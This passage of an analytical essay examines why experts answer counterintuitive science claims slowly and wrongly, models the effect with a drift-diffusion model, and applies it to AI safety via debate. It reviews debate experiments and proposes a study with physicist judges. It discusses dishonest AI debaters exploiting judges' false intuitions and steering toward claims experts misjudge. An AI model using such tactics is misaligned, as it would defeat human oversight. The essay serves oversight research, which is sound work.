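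A general decline in thinking probably can't explain them either. In a later study, Zaitchik and Solomon gave patients tasks about physical objects that were as demanding as the tasks about life, and the patients had no particular difficulty.

If learning biology had erased the childhood idea of life, losing that knowledge should have left the patients confused or unsure, not animistic. De Cruz (2009), in *How persistent are intuitive (erroneous) beliefs?*, suggests that scientific knowledge had only masked the preference for purposes. But the patients may have worked out their answers afresh. Someone who has forgotten what biologists mean by life can still see that animals move and trees don't, and could use that clue to reach the same answer as a child. This explanation is hard to rule out because both explanations predict the same mistakes.

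In a comment on De Cruz's essay, the anthropologist Dan Sperber distinguishes intuitions from theories that people improvise when asked an odd question. He recommends studying intuitions through what people expect to happen, as shown by behavior such as where they stand to catch a ball. Few people wonder why rain exists until a psychologist asks them, so their answer may be an improvised theory, whether they are four or eighty years old.

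De Cruz also describes an experiment with expert physicists that comes closer to what Sperber recommends. Kozhevnikov and Hegarty (2001) showed them moving objects that froze and then vanished, and asked them to remember where the objects had been. The physicists typically remembered an object as a little further along its path than it was, in a way that fitted the intuitive idea of impetus better than Newton's laws. They had no statement to interpret, so unfamiliar examples and disputed wording can't explain the result. But the result may reflect how people see and remember motion rather than a belief that a stored force keeps things going.

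The childhood theory of life may be less different from the adult one than Piaget thought. Leddon, Waxman and Medin (2008), in *Unmasking “Alive”*, argue that people often use "alive" only for things that move and act, as animals do. When the researchers used less ambiguous words, children readily grouped plants with people and other animals. If so, some mistakes that seem to show a missing concept come from the ambiguity of the word. That would also weaken the inference from Zaitchik and Solomon's patients, who may have kept the everyday meaning of "alive" after losing the biological one.

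Even if the childhood theory did survive in these patients, their answers don't show that healthy people suppress it. Losing the scientific answer would be enough to make patients give a weaker one, whether or not they had been suppressing it.

### How a lag can arise without suppression

The drift-diffusion model, a simple mathematical model that psychologists often use to describe quick choices between two answers, produces both a lag and extra errors under time pressure, although it contains no intuition to suppress. In the model, a person accumulates evidence little by little. At each moment the total moves towards the correct answer by a small average amount, plus random noise. The person answers correctly if the total reaches +*a* first, and wrongly if it reaches −*a* first.

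The average speed of movement towards the correct answer is the drift, *v*. It is higher when the evidence is clearer. The distance *a* represents caution, because a cautious person waits for more evidence before answering. If the noise has a standard size of one unit, then:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*av*))

mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as *av* grows. Suppose that congruent statements have a drift of 2 and incongruent ones a drift of 1.2, and that they are otherwise the same. With *a* = 1, a person gets 1 / (1 + e^(−4)) = 98.2% of congruent statements right and 1 / (1 + e^(−2.4)) = 91.7% of incongruent ones. The table also shows a hurried person, with *a* = 0.5, and a more careful one.

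| Caution (*a*) | Correct, congruent | Correct, incongruent | Accuracy gap | Time, congruent | Time, incongruent | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 76.9% | 11.2 points | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 98.2% | 91.7% | 6.5 points | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 1.5 | 99.8% | 97.3% | 2.4 points | 0.75 | 1.18 | 0.44 |

Hurrying widens the accuracy gap from 6.5 points to 11.2 only because people wait for less evidence before answering. An experimenter might easily conclude instead that they had run out of time to override an intuition.

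The model doesn't show that the old belief has gone. Incongruent statements might have a lower drift rate because people learned the scientific fact less firmly, as Scientific American suggests. Alternatively, the scientific belief might contribute 2 to the drift towards the right answer while an intuitive belief subtracts 0.8, which would give the same net rate of 1.2. A lag and a wider gap under pressure are therefore compatible with the two beliefs coexisting, but neither is evidence of a separate stage in which people suppress the intuition.

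The careful person in the table has the smallest accuracy gap and the longest lag. Caution may therefore partly explain why Shtulman and Harrington found a longer lag but a slightly smaller accuracy gap in older adults than in students (16 points against 18). If age made the older adults more cautious, their longer lag needn't mean that their intuitions had grown stronger. But more caution should also have made them more accurate overall, and they weren't, so caution can't be the only difference.

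The model fits the physical scientists' answers to purpose explanations well. Halving caution (*a*) in the model turns an error rate of 15% into one of about 30%, and the scientists' error rate in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* rose from 15% to 29% under time pressure. The model fits their answers to control sentences much less well. If unhurried scientists got 3% of these wrong, the same drop in caution should have raised the figure to about 15%, but it rose by only about three points. Time pressure may therefore have a particular effect on judgments of purpose explanations. However, excluding people who did badly on the controls limited how far control errors could rise, and a bias towards answering "true" could have hidden some of the increase.

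The results of the seven-minute lesson also fit the model poorly. If the students were equally cautious before and after the lesson, their lag should have dropped by about a quarter as their accuracy improved. It did, but it also dropped by about that much in the untaught subject, where the accuracy gap had not shrunk.

### Results that would separate the accounts

The timing of wrong answers is more informative here than the timing of right ones, but most of the studies of experts timed only right answers. In the simple model, errors take as long on average as correct answers. On the override account, people make errors when they give an intuitive answer before they can stop themselves, so errors on incongruent statements should be unusually fast.

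Fast errors could also occur because people sometimes lean towards one answer before they have read the statement. In that case, errors on congruent statements should be fast as well. If only the errors on incongruent statements were unusually fast, that would be good evidence for an intuition that arrives early.

Roberts and colleagues found that participants took similar times to accept and reject purpose explanations. This fits the simple model better than the override account, but testing experts would be a better way to compare the two. Some of the data already exist, because Shtulman and Harrington also recorded how long the professors took to give wrong answers.

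Very short deadlines could separate the accounts more clearly. Researchers could ask biologists whether various things are alive and vary how long they have to answer, using deadlines such as a quarter of a second, half a second and a full second. In the simple model, accuracy on plants starts at 50%, the level expected from guessing, and rises more slowly than accuracy on animals. If intuition comes first, accuracy on plants should at some point fall well below 50%, because for a moment the biologists would have only the wrong answer.

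The hurried Australian students tested by Roberts and colleagues rejected only 40% of the false purpose explanations. In the simple model, less caution alone can't push accuracy below 50% if the evidence favours the right answer. Accuracy could fall that low if the students had a general tendency to press "true", or if some of them believed the explanations. The hurried physical scientists still rejected 71%, so at 3.2 seconds they showed no sign of a moment when only the wrong answer was available, though a deadline that long may be too late to detect one.

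## What this means for judges of timed debates

Experts' slow and mistaken answers could matter for one proposal to supervise AI systems that know more than their human supervisors. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggests having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. Each system gives an answer, the two take turns arguing, and the judge decides which one won. Developers would train both systems to win, so each should learn to point out flaws in the other's argument, including those the judge would have missed.

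The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting, and counterintuitive science looks like a difficult one for debate. Suppose two systems debate whether an iceberg contains more thermal energy than a cup of hot coffee. It does, because it has far more moving molecules, even though each one moves more slowly. The dishonest debater only has to remind the judge that ice is cold, which is easier than explaining why the iceberg still has more thermal energy.

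A mistake that many judges share would do more damage than random slips. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates, because human time is expensive. Random slips by different people would tend to cancel out in the training data, but the model would probably learn a wrong intuition that the judges shared.

### How long judges have had

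The first experiments with human judges set strict time limits, and debate did not help. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave 194 crowd workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a long text, usually a science fiction story of about 5,000 words. The workers could look at the story, short excerpts from it and one written argument for each answer. They were most accurate when they had the excerpts without the arguments.

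In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added the replies that a debate normally has and allowed five minutes for each judgement. Judges were right 72.8% of the time after the opening arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. Without any arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time at both stages.

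Two later experiments had better results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) set no time limit. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, argued about stories that the judge could not read. The judge decided when to stop, and lost a twentieth of a point for each extra round. Judges were right in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of sessions with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters and transcripts of up to 900 words. Judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help.

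This improvement should not be credited to the extra time, because the judges also had different access to the story. Judges in the two earlier experiments could search it, and with excerpts alone they already got almost three-quarters of the questions right. Judges in the later experiments could not see the story, so they had much more to learn from the debaters.

All four experiments relied mainly on fiction, so judges had few existing beliefs for a debater to overcome. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used real science and technology instead, and asked people beforehand what they believed. Some people believed, for example, that no aircraft can reliably fly faster than sound. Each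 person then read one debate of up to 600 words between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

In the main experiment, 92 judges improved from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after it. The 45 judges who began with the wrong general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most were still wrong after the debate, and this rise was not statistically significant on its own. The percentages imply that 36 of the 45 started with the wrong answer and only 13 of those 36 changed to the right one.

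Across all 92 judges, about 35% of those who started with the wrong answer switched, compared with about 11% of those who started with the right one, so the improvement wasn't just due to people guessing again.

Still, the belief that supersonic aircraft don't exist is not an intuitive theory. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics on which people would have weak beliefs, and people may give up such beliefs more easily than the idea that cold things contain no heat. The paper compares its results with a 2025 study by Rahman and colleagues on COVID-19 and climate change, where beliefs are probably firmer. In that study, debate helped the human judges less, but they also started out more accurate.

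Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. Judges had to spend a minimum time on each turn before they could vote. They were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The honest side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the difference may mean only that the stories in which it spoke first were easier. Liu and colleagues describe the difference as a substantial effect of speaking order. They also found that persuasive style shifted verdicts towards whichever side used it.

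| Study | Limit on the judge or the debate | Correct with debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 90 seconds, plus 30 to submit | 68–72%, depending on the type of question | 72–74% with excerpts only |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 5 minutes per judgement | 72.2% | 74.8% without arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | No time limit, small penalty per round | 84% | 74% with a single adviser |
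| Khan and colleagues | Three rounds, 900 words | 88% | 78% with a single adviser |
| Carro and colleagues | Three rounds, 600 words | 57.6% | 41.3% before the debate |
| Liu and colleagues | Minimum reading time per turn | 63% or 41% | None without a debate |

### From seconds to minutes

The physicists in the brain scanner took 0.64 seconds longer on incongruent physics statements than on congruent ones. At that rate, 100 incongruent claims would take a judge about one extra minute. The physicists' statements averaged about nine words, so 100 of them would fill a 900-word transcript, which takes nearly four minutes to read at 240 words a minute. But a debate in which every sentence conflicted with intuition would be very strange, and five such claims would add about three seconds.

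The delay could be longer if judges have to work something out. The elite mathematics students took an extra seven seconds when a subtraction problem was about marbles instead of floors, and ten steps like that would add over a minute. A judge with ten or fifteen minutes would still have time for that.

A strict limit might do more harm by forcing judges to read too fast. Five minutes for a 900-word transcript leaves about three seconds for each nine-word sentence. Under a similar deadline of 3.2 seconds, physical scientists accepted about twice as many false purpose explanations as they did without a limit. But those scientists had to judge every sentence, whereas a debate judge can skim most of a transcript and reread the sentence that matters. The limit should therefore leave time for rereading, especially if the debaters disagree about something counterintuitive.

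### From single claims to a verdict

Mistakes are a bigger worry than delays. The physicists judged 80.6% of incongruent physics statements correctly, compared with 96.3% of congruent ones. They used less than half the time allowed, so a shortage of time probably doesn't explain most of their mistakes.

Suppose a verdict depends on five incongruent claims, and a judge is as accurate as the physicists on each one, independently of the others. The chance of judging all five correctly is 0.806⁵, or about 34%. For five congruent claims, it is 0.963⁵, or about 83%.

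Mistakes are probably not independent, because a judge who is confused about heat may misjudge several claims about heat. If mistakes clustered completely, so that each judge got either all five claims right or all five wrong, the chance of getting all five right would be 80.6%. Judges would still average about one mistake per five claims, but fewer judges would make any.

Nor does a correct verdict always require judging every claim correctly. The table shows how much this matters, again assuming independent mistakes.

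| What the judge must get right | Five incongruent claims | Five congruent claims |
|---|---|---|
| All five claims | 34% | 83% |
| One decisive claim | 81% | 96% |
| At least three of the five | 95% | Over 99% |

Irving and colleagues expect well-trained debaters to follow a single line of argument until they reach a statement that the judge can assess. If so, the verdict may depend on one claim, and the relevant figure is closer to 81% than to 34%. The judge would still reach the wrong verdict in about one debate in five if the decisive claim is counterintuitive. The error rate could be higher, because 80.6% is an average over 32 statements that researchers chose, and a dishonest debater trained to win might learn to steer the debate towards the claims experts most often get wrong.

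On the other hand, the physicists judged bare sentences without an explanation of why an ice cube contains thermal energy, whereas a judge would hear the honest debater's explanation. Shtulman and Young's seven-minute lesson raised students' accuracy on incongruent statements from 81% to 92%. If an explanation in a debate worked equally well, the chance of judging all five claims correctly would rise from 34% to about 66%, but the students, unlike a judge, heard nobody argue against the lesson.

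A skilled, honest opponent can fail to correct a judge's false intuition. Michael and colleagues examined the debates that judges got wrong, and in 29% of them the dishonest debater had appealed to such an intuition. This was only about seven debates, and the intuitions were about the events of a story.

### More time and a second vote

There is only weak evidence that giving judges more time helps. While preparing their first experiment, Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, because some workers said a minute was too short to read the arguments. The longer limits made almost no difference. In the main experiment, workers who saw the arguments typically submitted an answer after 57 of their 90 seconds, and those with longer average times were no more accurate.

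These were crowd workers answering questions about stories, so the result may not apply to a physicist who needs a moment to resist an intuition. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that even two minutes may have been too short. But physical scientists still accepted 15% of false purpose explanations with no time limit, so extra time can't fully solve the problem.

A debate judge who runs out of time should be able to leave the question undecided, so that an unfinished judgement doesn't count as a verdict. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people, some with an AI assistant, had ten minutes to check whether each court case met a list of legal requirements. The software marked any requirement they hadn't finished checking as satisfied.

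Another possible remedy is to have judges vote, wait and then cast a final vote, but the closest evidence is discouraging. People with unlimited time to reconsider trivia questions like the one about Moses and the ark corrected few of their first mistakes. In one experiment by Carro and colleagues, people voted after reading a debate, discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes and voted again. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. A pause without discussion might work differently, but it's hard to see why it would prompt someone to reconsider an answer that still seems obvious.

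Preventing judges from stopping too early looks more promising. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge could feel sure after any of these statements and change their mind after the next.

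In a third of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides. The penalty for continuing was small. A judge who gave the right answer a probability of 80% would gain from another round if it raised that probability to 83%. Michael and colleagues suggest, but did not test, requiring an extra round in both situations. If this had corrected every such verdict, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 89%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some of these judges also made other mistakes.

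### Refuting the intuition

Carro and colleagues' results suggest that hearing both sides matters more than hearing a longer argument. People who questioned a single AI adviser did not become more accurate (51.3% before and 48.8% after), but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. People who read a debate became more accurate, and their confidence rose less.

Yet the counter-arguments in the five-minute experiment made no difference, possibly because their writers were answering another written argument and knew nothing about what the judge was thinking. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges wrote comments and gave probabilities after each round, so the honest debater could find out which intuition was misleading them. But the dishonest debater saw the same comments and could exploit that intuition.

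Students benefited from the lessons that identified the mistaken belief and gave a counterexample. An honest debater could do the same by saying that people often confuse temperature with total thermal energy, and then comparing a cup of warm water with a warm swimming pool. This seems more likely to work than repeating that the iceberg contains more energy, but none of these debate studies compared the two approaches.

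Asking judges which piece of evidence their verdict depends on might also help. Among the people who explained their verdicts to Liu and colleagues, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But people may have mentioned physical evidence mainly in stories where it was decisive, so this doesn't show that directing judges towards it would make them more accurate.

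### Judges who know the field

Using experts as judges would probably reduce errors but not remove them, since the physicists got almost one in five incongruent statements wrong even in their own field.

Experts may also gain less from a debate because they have less to learn. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. We therefore can't use results from people who knew nothing about a story to estimate how much a debate would help a physicist judge a physics question. Even if experts gain less, they can still be more accurate than other judges both before and after the debate.

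Skill at judging may matter as much as knowledge of the subject. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the better half of the judges were each right in at least 90% of the debates between people, although none had read the stories. Some of the difference between judges will be luck, because each judged a limited number of debates.

A panel of experts would help only if its members made different mistakes. Three independent judges who were each right 80.6% of the time would reach the right majority verdict about 90% of the time. But if a particular claim misled most experts, so that only 40% of them got it right, a majority of three would be right only about 35% of the time. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and combined their votes. The groups were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more.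 Those people probably had varied reasons for being wrong about unfamiliar technology, whereas physicists who share an intuition about heat might all be wrong for the same reason.

### An experiment with expert judges

None of these debate studies varied the time limit for expert judges on counterintuitive science. The only one that varied the limit used crowd workers and stories, and the studies of experts tested them on single sentences rather than debates.

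A direct test could have physicists judge 900-word debates about physics, with either four or fifteen minutes per debate. In half of the debates, the right answer would conflict with intuition. The other half would cover questions with no intuitive wrong answer, such as which of two obscure metals melts at a higher temperature. Other physicists would first judge the questions without a time limit, so that the researchers could match the two halves for difficulty and remove any question whose official answer experts dispute. Each debate would appear in two versions, with the honest side speaking first in one and second in the other.

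If the short limit reduced accuracy more on counterintuitive questions than on equally difficult neutral ones, experts would need extra time particularly for the counterintuitive ones. If accuracy on counterintuitive questions were equally low at four minutes and at fifteen, improving the explanations would be better than extending the limit. To separate these possibilities, the researchers could also vary whether the honest debater explicitly refutes the intuition or only argues for the right answer. Asking judges for a provisional verdict halfway through would show who changed their mind, but the researchers should ask only some judges, because committing to an answer might make people stick to it.

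Such an experiment would need more experts than most of the studies of single statements had. Suppose the short limit cut accuracy from 90% to 80% on counterintuitive questions and left it at 90% on neutral ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the researchers would need about 340 verdicts for each combination of time limit and question type, or roughly 70 physicists judging 20 debates each. Testing refutation as well would require more verdicts.
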